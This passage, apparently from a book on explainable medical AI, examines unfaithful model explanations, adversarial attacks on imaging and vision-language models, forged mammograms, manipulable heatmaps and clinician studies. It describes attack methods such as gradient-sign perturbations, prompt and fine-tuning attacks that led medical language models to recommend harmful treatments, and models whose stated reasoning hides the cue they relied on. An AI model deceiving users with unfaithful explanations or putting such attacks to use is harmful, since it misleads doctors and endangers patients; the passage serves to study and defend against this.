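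Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, since most questions don't come with one. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without hints by asking models both whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The rate of such patterns was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, one of the models whose explanations so often left out the hints. This kind of test finds only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so it misses a model that always relies on the same unstated cue.

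Developers have since replaced all these models, and the rates for current ones may differ. The experiments also used general knowledge and reasoning questions, not X-rays. But hints are common in hospitals. A referral letter may say that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and a model that receives the letter with the X-ray could adopt that diagnosis and then write a plausible explanation about the lower left lung. The doctor could not tell from the explanation that the model was repeating her colleague's opinion. She could check by deleting the remark from the letter and running the model again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

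## Adversarial examples, test accuracy and the stability of explanations

A doctor who can't judge a network's reasons can still rely on its record of correct predictions. Adversarial examples seem to undermine that record. Researchers can change a network's correct diagnosis into a confident wrong one by altering an X-ray so slightly that a radiologist wouldn't notice. Similar alterations can move the bright patch on an explanatory heatmap without changing the diagnosis.

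### Average cases and worst cases

Developers measure test accuracy by running the network, f, once on each of n held-out films. If film xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ,

test accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For robust accuracy, an attacker may alter each film first:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum over all changes δ no larger than ε

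Here δ is a list of changes, one for each input, and ε is the most that any input may change. A film counts as correct only if the network gets it right under every permitted change. Making no change is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never be higher than test accuracy.

Nobody can try every change to an image. Even if each of a film's 50,176 pixels could only stay the same or become one step brighter or darker, the film would have 3^50,176 versions. Researchers instead search for a change that causes a mistake, but one may exist even if they don't find it. Most published figures for robust accuracy are therefore upper limits that a better search can lower. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) mentions a series of promising defences that other researchers quickly broke.

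### Many small changes that add up

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why tiny changes are enough. Networks designed for colour photographs take three numbers per pixel, so a film of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs. Let brightness run from 0 to 1 and let the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring their signs. An attacker who knows the signs can darken every input with a positive weight and brighten every input with a negative one. If each input moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, all the changes push the score the same way:

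shift in z = 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

For the film in the opening example, z would fall from 2.3 to about 1.7 and the output from 0.91 to 0.85. Changing each input by four steps out of 255 would bring the output just below 0.5, and few people would notice the change.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have equal size, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less than the attacker's changes do. A network can therefore perform well on films with ordinary graininess and still fail on a film that someone has altered on purpose.

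Linear models are as readable as a model can be, since anyone can print their weights and check their sums, but *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that they are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Readable design has other advantages, but it doesn't protect a model against these attacks.

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but at any given film it has a slope for each pixel, as in a gradient heatmap. The gradient-sign idea, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, treats those slopes like the weights of a linear model:

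δᵢ = ε × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

L is the training error, and the sign shows whether brightening or darkening input i would increase it. Training reduces this error by adjusting the weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and increases the error by adjusting the film. The slopes change as the film changes, so stronger attacks take several small steps and recalculate the slopes each time.

### Attacks on medical networks

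Finlayson and colleagues built three networks modelled on well-known medical systems to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The attacks could change each input by at most 0.02, and the altered images looked normal to people.

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attacker has the network | Attacker has only a similar network |
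|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Pneumothorax | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The last column covers images that were altered using a separately trained network of the same design and then given to the target. This is the more realistic test, because a real attacker would rarely have the manufacturer's trained network. Such an attack is also easier in medicine than it might seem, because most developers start from one of a few public network designs.

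The confidence scores gave no useful warning. The pneumothorax network's average confidence was 96.1 per cent on unaltered films, 100 per cent on films altered by an attacker who had the network, and 92.6 per cent on films altered by an attacker who had only a similar one. A doctor who double-checked only low-confidence predictions would have missed most of the errors.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried visible patches, like stickers, that work on any image. Patches designed with access to the network reduced accuracy to below 1 per cent, and those designed without it reduced accuracy to below 10 per cent. As a control, they pasted patches from ordinary images that the network confidently placed in the wrong class, and accuracy stayed between 67.5 and 92.1 per cent. Covering part of the image therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

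Ma and colleagues found medical images significantly more vulnerable to attack than everyday photographs, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). They suggested that complex textures make a network's error more sensitive to small changes, and that networks designed for photographs may be larger than medical tasks require. The same group found that simple detectors could separate altered medical images from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.98. But Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already got past ten detectors in 2017, showing that attackers who know about a detector can often avoid it.

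### Models that answer in words

More recent attacks target vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained such models on questions about eight kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope images. Models with ordinary training answered 95 per cent of questions correctly on unaltered images and about 25 per cent under attack. A model trained to resist attacks answered 84.45 per cent correctly under the same attacks.

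Their defence also includes randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many copies of the image with random noise added, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain overall size could alter the prediction. This gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, which a failed search for attacks can't provide.

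Pramana and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning resisted attacks better than models trained only to follow instructions. This is an argument for training models to give reasons, but a model's answers can become harder to overturn without its stated reasons becoming more faithful.

An attacker can mislead a model without changing the diseased area of an image. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background in 1,000 medical images, aiming for diagnoses that were wrong but believable. They prepared the changes on other, publicly available models and tested them on six vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. A language model graded the success of each attack from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 for InternVL, a small open model, and between 0.46 and 0.48 for Gemini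 2.5 Pro. These grades aren't error rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages from Finlayson's experiment, but they show that the attack carried over to a large commercial model whose weights the attackers didn't have.

Misleading information can have a similar effect. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that most of the medical vision-language models it tested, including models with high scores on standard tests, did much worse when the input contained misleading information. Someone with no technical skill could put such information in a referral letter.

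### Forged mammograms

A different kind of attack changes what an image shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained one network to detect breast cancer on mammograms and others to forge mammograms by adding cancerous tissue to normal images and removing it from images with cancer. The detector classified 363 of the original images correctly, but changed its answer on the forged versions of 251 of them (69.1 per cent). Removing cancer changed its answer more often (42 of 44 images) than adding it did (209 of 319).

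Five breast radiologists then judged which images in a mixture of real and forged ones were real. The share of forgeries they identified ranged from 29 per cent, for a reader with 14 years of experience, to 71 per cent, for one with seven. After they studied 100 forgeries beside the originals, two readers found more forgeries, two did about as well as before, and the least experienced reader's detection rate fell from 44 to 27 per cent. One of the two who improved also became worse at recognising real images, falling from 65 to 49 per cent.

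If someone has removed all visible signs of a tumour from an image, "no cancer" is the right reading of the image, though the wrong diagnosis for the patient. The detector that Zhou and colleagues describe as fooled classified the forgeries by what they now showed with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for real cancers and non-cancers. A good radiologist might have given the same answers. The experiment is strong evidence that hospitals must protect their images, but much weaker evidence that the network reads images badly. Finlayson's altered images still showed the original disease or its absence, so his experiment is better evidence of misreading.

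### Does a robust accuracy of zero discredit the test accuracy?

The case against relying on accuracy figures runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor who can't inspect a network's reasons has to rely on its test accuracy.
2. A network with a test accuracy of 95 per cent can have a robust accuracy of zero.
3. The altered films look the same to her as the originals, so the network must be responding to something other than the signs she uses.
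4. The test accuracy therefore gives her no good reason to believe the network's prediction for her patient.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Test accuracy estimates how often the network is right on films from a particular source, and hardly any of those films have been altered by an attacker. If attackers alter a share a of the films, the accuracy in use is

(1 − a) × test accuracy + a × accuracy on altered films

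Finlayson's pneumothorax network has an accuracy of 94.9 per cent on unaltered films and zero on altered ones, so altering one film in 1,000 would reduce its overall accuracy only to 94.8 per cent. The test accuracy is still a very good guide for a doctor whose films come straight from her own hospital's scanner. But if a clinic alters 30 per cent of the films it sends to an insurer, accuracy falls to 66 per cent for the insurer, and the added errors all favour the clinic. The same test accuracy can therefore justify trust in one setting but not in the other. A defender of computational reliabilism can accept this, since a process can be reliable under some conditions but not others.

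The claim that the network responds to something the doctor doesn't use is more troubling, because it would matter even without an attacker.

### Features that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by tiny changes to the image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

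In their best experiment, they altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled it with the network's wrong answer. A photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing.

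| Training images | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks did far better than guessing. In the last row, the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the networks learned enough from the invisible patterns to get many normal photographs right. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". If they are right, even a perfect heatmap method would highlight patterns that mean nothing to a doctor.

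Later work weakens the claim that these patterns are genuine features of the objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on the patterns in four ways, three of them without labels. They scored each result relative to training on the original photographs, with 1 meaning equally useful. In the worst of the four, robust features scored 0.791 on the small photographs and non-robust features scored 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that work for one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and result from blind spots in one particular set of weights. So a successful attack on a network doesn't by itself prove that the network normally relies on invisible patterns.

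*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* provides some direct evidence from medicine. It compares the effect of blurring mammograms on networks and on ten radiologists, who read 720 exams blurred to different degrees. For soft-tissue lesions, the networks depended on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. For tiny calcium deposits, the comparison was inconclusive.

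A network can make reliable predictions from signs that doctors don't recognize. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do, and this isn't generally considered an artifact of the data. But a doctor can't use her medical knowledge to judge whether a sign she can't see will still be reliable with a new scanner or a different group of patients. She can only find out by testing the network under those conditions.

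### Who would alter a scan?

Finlayson and colleagues mostly consider attackers who want money. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer required a network to confirm melanoma before paying for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could alter borderline photographs until the network classified them as melanoma, and a human reviewer would find it hard to prove that anything was wrong. A drug company could alter scans so that tumours appeared to respond to its drug. An insurer could alter images to hide mild disease and avoid paying for treatment.

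An insurer could check for a scan substituted from another patient by comparing it with earlier images, because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as individual as fingerprints. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass that check.

The Berkman Klein Center (2019) noted that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, agreed that attacks on imaging systems weren't very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer or regulator using such systems to approve claims. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would use them to hurt patients, and pointed out that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few had felt motivated to do it. He was more worried about existing behaviour, such as choosing the combination of billing codes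 most likely to get past an insurer's software. A clinic does something similar, without altering any image, when it takes several images of a patient and submits only the most favourable one.

The danger therefore depends on how the network is used. People have little reason to alter films when a hospital uses the network only to help its own doctors read them, but someone does have a reason if the network also decides who gets paid. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggest that regulators should assess how well medical devices resist such attacks, which seems most urgent for devices that decide payment.

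### Secure images and robust training

Hospitals can make alterations harder without changing the network. A scanner could store a hash, a short code calculated from all the pixel values, as soon as it takes an image. Changing one pixel would change the hash, so anyone could later discover the alteration. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this but note two weaknesses. An attacker could fix a patch to the camera lens, so that the image is already altered when the scanner calculates the hash. Hospitals also update their systems slowly. Switching from one set of diagnostic codes to the next took up to 15 years and cost large health centres as much as $20 million each.

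Developers can also train the network to resist. In adversarial training, they choose the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over films of [max L(x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε

For each training film, the software searches for the most damaging permitted change and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered film. Patterns that a tiny change can reverse become useless, so the network learns to rely on others.

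This usually costs some accuracy on ordinary images. In a well-known experiment with the small CIFAR-10 photographs, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported in 2017 that adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Finlayson and colleagues call the choice an ethical conundrum and ask developers to make the trade-off explicit. With Madry's figures, that is easy to do. Robust training increases the total number of correct answers only if

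a × (45.8 − 3.5) > (1 − a) × (95.2 − 87.3)

which means that attackers would have to alter about 16 per cent of all images. Below that level, patients lose more from the drop in ordinary accuracy than they gain from the protection, unless the errors that attackers cause are much more harmful than the others. For a hospital reading its own films, 16 per cent is absurdly high.

Newer models may lose less accuracy when trained for robustness. The robust versions of *Aloe-Vision* did better than the standard ones against misleading inputs and almost equally well on standard tests. Their robustness training used X-rays of fractures, but the benefit extended to other specialities and kinds of image. However, the training mostly defended against misleading cues, which a model can learn to ignore without giving up any visual pattern that helps it read a scan.

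### Scanners and hospitals

Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine. The first problem he listed was dataset shift, in which the patients, equipment or recording practices differ from those in the training data. The pneumonia network that Zech's group tested lost more than a tenth of its AUC on unaltered films in Indiana, and the COVID-19 networks failed in new hospitals for similar reasons.

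An attack does far more damage to the prediction for a single film, but a shift in the data can cause more errors overall because it affects every film. If a new scanner reduces accuracy by five percentage points, a hospital that reads 10,000 films a year gets 500 extra errors, while an attacker who alters 20 films causes at most 20. Images of unusual patients can also cause errors without an attacker. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used such images, termed "natural adversarial images", to reveal critical weaknesses in vision-language models.

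Robust accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network will work with a hospital's new scanner. It accounts for every possible change to an image within a small limit, including many that no scanner would produce, but not for larger changes. A different contrast setting can easily change most pixels by 30 steps out of 255, which is far outside the usual limit. A network might therefore work well with the new scanner despite a robust accuracy of zero, or fail even though no small change alters its predictions.

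The two problems may share a cause. Scanners differ in sharpness, noise and image compression, all of which affect fine detail, so a network that depends on fine detail is probably more vulnerable to both. Finlayson similarly says that adversarial examples show that current models don't encode what should stay the same about a disease when the image changes. That gives developers a good reason to study adversarial examples, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a network would learn more from testing it on several hundred of its own recent films.

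### Heatmaps that change while the diagnosis stays the same

Explanations have a similar weakness. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and looked for tiny changes that would alter the heatmap but not the label. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score back through the layers by comparison with a reference image. All three were vulnerable, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one case, they moved the highlighted area from a lorry to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the photograph as a lorry.

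Random changes also affected which pixels ranked as most important. When Ghorbani and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel's value at random by eight steps out of 255, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the heatmaps didn't change much. The top 1,000 are only about 2 per cent of the image, so a pixel can drop out by falling slightly in the ranking. Under random noise, a doctor could probably still rely on the broad area a heatmap highlights, but shouldn't read anything into the individual bright dots.

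Explanations based on examples can also change. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a network to tell roses from sunflowers and used influence functions, which estimate which training images mattered most to a prediction. After a small, deliberate change to the test image, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. One sunflower kept its correct label, but the images given as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

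The linear model helps to explain what is going on. Its slopes are its weights, which are the same for every image, so nobody can change its gradient heatmap by altering the image, although changing its prediction is easy. In a deep network, the slopes vary from image to image. For a small change δ,

change in the slopes ≈ H × δ

where H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly each slope changes. For a linear model, every entry in H is zero. A prediction can therefore be fragile when its explanation is stable, and the reverse. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that in deep networks the changes that most affect the explanation tend to be almost unrelated to the ones that most affect the prediction.

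Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the heatmap would show. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. In another case, the heatmap spelled out that someone had manipulated the explanation. The manipulation worked on all six explanation methods they tested, with 100 photographs for each. No classification changed, and the network's outputs typically shifted by about a thousandth. Grad-CAM was not among the six, so the results don't directly show how easily someone could manipulate a heatmap like CheXNet's.

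They also proved a limit on how far a gradient heatmap can move. All the images for which the network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient points straight out from it. On a flat surface it points the same way everywhere, but on a sharply curved one, a short step can turn it a long way:

change in heatmap direction ≤ |λ| × d

λ is the greatest curvature nearby, and d is the distance travelled along the surface. Networks have sharp kinks because of operations such as ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore calculated the heatmap from a copy of the network with the kinks rounded off. This largely restored the original heatmaps, and averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad worked about as well. The heatmap then describes the rounded copy, however, while the prediction still comes from the original network. Some faithfulness is the price of the extra stability, and a developer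 should measure how much.

Ghorbani and colleagues note that the new heatmap correctly describes the slopes at the altered image, and that it changes because the network itself behaves differently there. This is a good defence of the method for a developer studying the network, but it doesn't help a doctor much. If a second exposure of the same lungs, taken a moment later, could produce the same diagnosis with a different heatmap, then the heatmap describes one set of pixel values and gives her very little information about her patient.

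The developer could also alter an explanation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that a model can be retrained to give almost any explanation the developer wants. Real chest films make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so a developer can keep the model's outputs on real films the same while changing its slopes in directions that lead away from them. A gradient heatmap depends on those slopes. A company could use this method to hide its model's reliance on a hospital's marker. Checking the film's hash would not detect this, because the film is unchanged.

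Explanations can also differ when no one is being dishonest. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compared models that measure the similarity between people's data in different ways. It found that explanations from one model may not be interchangeable with those from another, even when the models perform about equally well. Arun's group had seen much the same when they trained one network twice on the same chest X-rays.

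### Wrong predictions with convincing explanations

A wrong prediction with a normal-looking heatmap would be more dangerous for a doctor than the cases so far, in which the explanation changed but the prediction didn't. Xinyang Zhang and colleagues produced images with this effect in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020). They attacked networks and their explanation methods together, including in a test on skin cancer diagnosis, and could choose both the prediction and the heatmap. They suggest this is possible because the explanation only partly matches what the network does, so an attacker can change one without the other.

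Zhou's forged mammograms pose the same problem more simply. If someone adds a convincing tumour to an image, a faithful heatmap should highlight it. The heatmap would then be both faithful and plausible even though the patient is healthy.

Written explanations may be even more persuasive. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks that changed a model's instructions or its training. The attacked models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Language models can produce plausible justifications for such recommendations. A pharmacist would know that the ibuprofen was a mistake, but someone without medical training might find the justification reassuring.

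The odds formula from the philosophical argument shows how much damage this does. In that argument's example, a plausible explanation of the more selective kind raised the doctor's confidence from 85 to 94 per cent. Now suppose attackers alter 50 of every 1,000 films. The network is wrong on all 50, and 90 per cent of its explanations for them look plausible, the same share as for its correct predictions.

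| Per 1,000 films, explanation plausible | No attack | 50 films altered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 765 | 727 |
| Prediction wrong | 45 | 88 |
| Chance of being right | 94% | 89% |

The number of wrong predictions with plausible explanations almost doubles. For the altered films, the explanation is no evidence that the prediction is right, because the attacker has made it look as good as the explanation of a correct prediction. The doctor can't adjust for this unless she knows how many films attackers alter, in which case she could also adjust the accuracy figure.

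An attacker who ignores the explanation may leave a clue. The attack by Ghosh and colleagues works partly by shifting the model's attention from the diseased area to the background, so an accurate heatmap might highlight an empty corner of the scan and make the doctor suspicious. Software could also add a little noise to each scan, recalculate the heatmap several times and warn the doctor if the highlighted area kept moving. Both checks are reasonable, but a hospital would have to test them on altered and unaltered scans, and an attacker who knows about a check can try to avoid it.

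Even without an attacker, explanations have the same limit as accuracy figures. If a hospital has counted how often plausible explanations accompany wrong predictions, the count applies only to films like the ones it counted. A new scanner can change both how often the network is right and how plausible its explanations look when it is wrong. An explanation therefore can't substitute for testing the network on films like the patient's.

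The doctor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same network and the same pixels. If the alteration is too small to see, she can still read the film as usual. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the wrong output doesn't match the visible signs of disease. If the image is forged, she would need an earlier film, a blood test or a new exposure. Her own reading doesn't help when a program such as IDx-DR works without a physician, or when it predicts something that no one can see on the image. In those cases, a convincing explanation may be the only thing left to check, and an attacker can forge that too.

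## Experiments with clinicians shown heatmaps, similar cases and feature lists

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not change a doctor's decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers must give doctors the same predictions with and without the explanation and compare their decisions. Some of the predictions must also be wrong, because a doctor who accepts every prediction will look excellent if the predictions are always right.

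### Separating the explanation from the prediction

If a is the share of cases in which the program is right, then

effect of the explanation = a × (change in doctors' accuracy when the program is right) + (1 − a) × (change when it is wrong)

An experiment should report both changes separately, because a hospital's program will rarely be right exactly as often as the one in the experiment.

Many headlines are instead based on comparing doctors who had AI and an explanation with doctors who had neither. This counts any benefit of the prediction as a benefit of the explanation. If doctors are right 80 per cent of the time alone and 86 per cent with the prediction, whether or not they also see a heatmap, the comparison shows a six-point gain even though the heatmap added nothing.

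Comparing overall accuracy with and without the explanation is better, but can still mislead. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors follow its advice 75 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If they err whenever they reject good advice and succeed whenever they reject bad advice, they get 65 cases right. If a heatmap makes them follow good and bad advice alike 85 per cent of the time, they get 71 right, although they are no better at telling the two apart. A change to the display that gave no information about the case might have had the same effect. For trust to become better justified, doctors have to accept more of the right advice or reject more of the wrong advice, without doing correspondingly worse at the other.

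### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used this design in a vignette study, in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged prepared cases instead of live patients. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

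They judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see only the predictions (231 people) or heatmaps as well (226 people). The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

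| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The paper's summary gives the 4.4 points as its main positive finding, but that figure compares AI plus heatmaps with no AI at all. The heatmaps account for only 1.5 of those points, and the two intervals overlap so much that even this difference may be due to chance.

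With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered it slightly further. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval allows. But any benefit was far too small to make the biased model safe, since clinicians who saw its heatmaps were still nine points less accurate than they had been with no AI.

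University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The team had trained a network to predict a patient's age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector, so it gave high scores to patients aged 80 or older. On one X-ray, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age, but not the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

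This should have been close to an ideal case for explanation, because the heatmap correctly showed which part of the image the network relied on, and anyone who knows where the lungs are could see that it was the wrong part.

Sarah Jabbour, the first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. That takes four steps. A clinician must know that the colours mark what affected the score, not where the disease is. She must then notice that the colours lie on bone, conclude that the score is no evidence of pneumonia, and disregard a number she has already seen. If 70 per cent of clinicians managed each step, and the steps were independent, only 24 per cent would manage all four. Those who did would at best return to their unaided accuracy of 73 per cent.

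A misplaced patch is also a weaker warning sign than it seems, because Saporta's group found that heatmaps often miss the right spot even when the network is correct. A doctor who has used such a program for a month may have learned to ignore odd heatmaps. The clinicians in this experiment, by contrast, saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three ordinary ones, which was too few for them to notice that the model kept highlighting bones.

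### Boxes, typical films and the speed of agreement

In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious program called ChestAId. They told the physicians that the program performed about as well as experts, but radiologists had written its advice and drawn its explanations. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays, selected at random, and wrong advice on the other two.

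Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the program had found them similar. Prinster and colleagues call the boxes "local" explanations and the typical X-rays "global" ones, although both came with advice about a single patient.

| | Boxes | Typical film |
|---|---|---|
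| Physicians' accuracy, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on the advice, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could easily be chance. Only 429 readings involved wrong advice, so the uncertainty is roughly eight points either way, even if we treat those readings as independent.

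Both groups did badly with wrong advice. For one X-ray showing a pneumothorax on the left side, 144 of 155 physicians gave the right diagnosis when the advice named it, compared with 11 of 58 when the advice was pneumonia in the lower left lung.

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification, by how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the advice. Boxes increased simple trust by almost the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong (1.37 and 1.32 on their scale). By the standard of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, the extra trust was therefore unwarranted. The physicians seem not to have noticed it, since the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they rated the advice or how confident they felt.

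When the advice was right, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes only if ChestAId displayed high confidence, while radiologists did better with them only if it displayed low confidence. The confidence figure was a random number between 65 and 94 per cent, though the experimenters drew tighter boxes when it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that high confidence combined with a precise box was especially persuasive to people with less training in reading films.

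All the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment shows that boxes beat typical films when the advice is right, but not that either is better than no explanation. It also doesn't establish which kind is better in general, because Ud Din and colleagues found that example-based explanations were more often linked to better decisions, and heatmaps mainly to better impressions.

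Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues adapted a prototype network to estimate fetal age from images, and they stress how much clinicians varied in their trust, reliance and performance. If some doctors improve with an explanation and others get worse, a hospital that adopts it because of a small average gain may harm the second group's patients.

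### Heatmaps before and after the answer

Another way to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction is to reveal them one at a time. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, more than half of them still in training, to grade the brain tumours on 25 MRI scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or lower-grade glioma. The surgeons first graded each scan unaided, then could change their answer after seeing the program's, and again after seeing a heatmap.

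The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the program's answer and 88.5 per cent with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The program alone was right on 88.0 per cent of the scans, and the surgeons did not significantly beat it when they had its answer, with or without the heatmap.

After seeing the program's answer, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, always to match it, and 36 of the changes were correct. After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13, nine correctly and four incorrectly. The surgeons ended up agreeing with the program more often, but the heatmaps gave them little help in spotting its mistakes.

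Jin and colleagues had tested 16 explanation methods and chosen SmoothGrad because it reflected their network most faithfully, so they had done more than most to rule out a bad heatmap as the cause. They instead blame the lack of content, since the coloured areas came without named clinical features or reasons that a surgeon could dispute. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. One heatmap for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for a prediction scored as wrong averaged 6.7, though the team has doubts about the official diagnosis for that scan. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but where it does, a plausible explanation is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

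The surgeons' trust in the program rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw figures for its performance on test scans, and was 6.6 after they had used it and its heatmaps on all 25 cases.

The surgeons had already answered twice before they saw a heatmap, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) reversed the order. Their 94 participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. They saw the plain film, then the heatmap, and finally the program's diagnosis. The program had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

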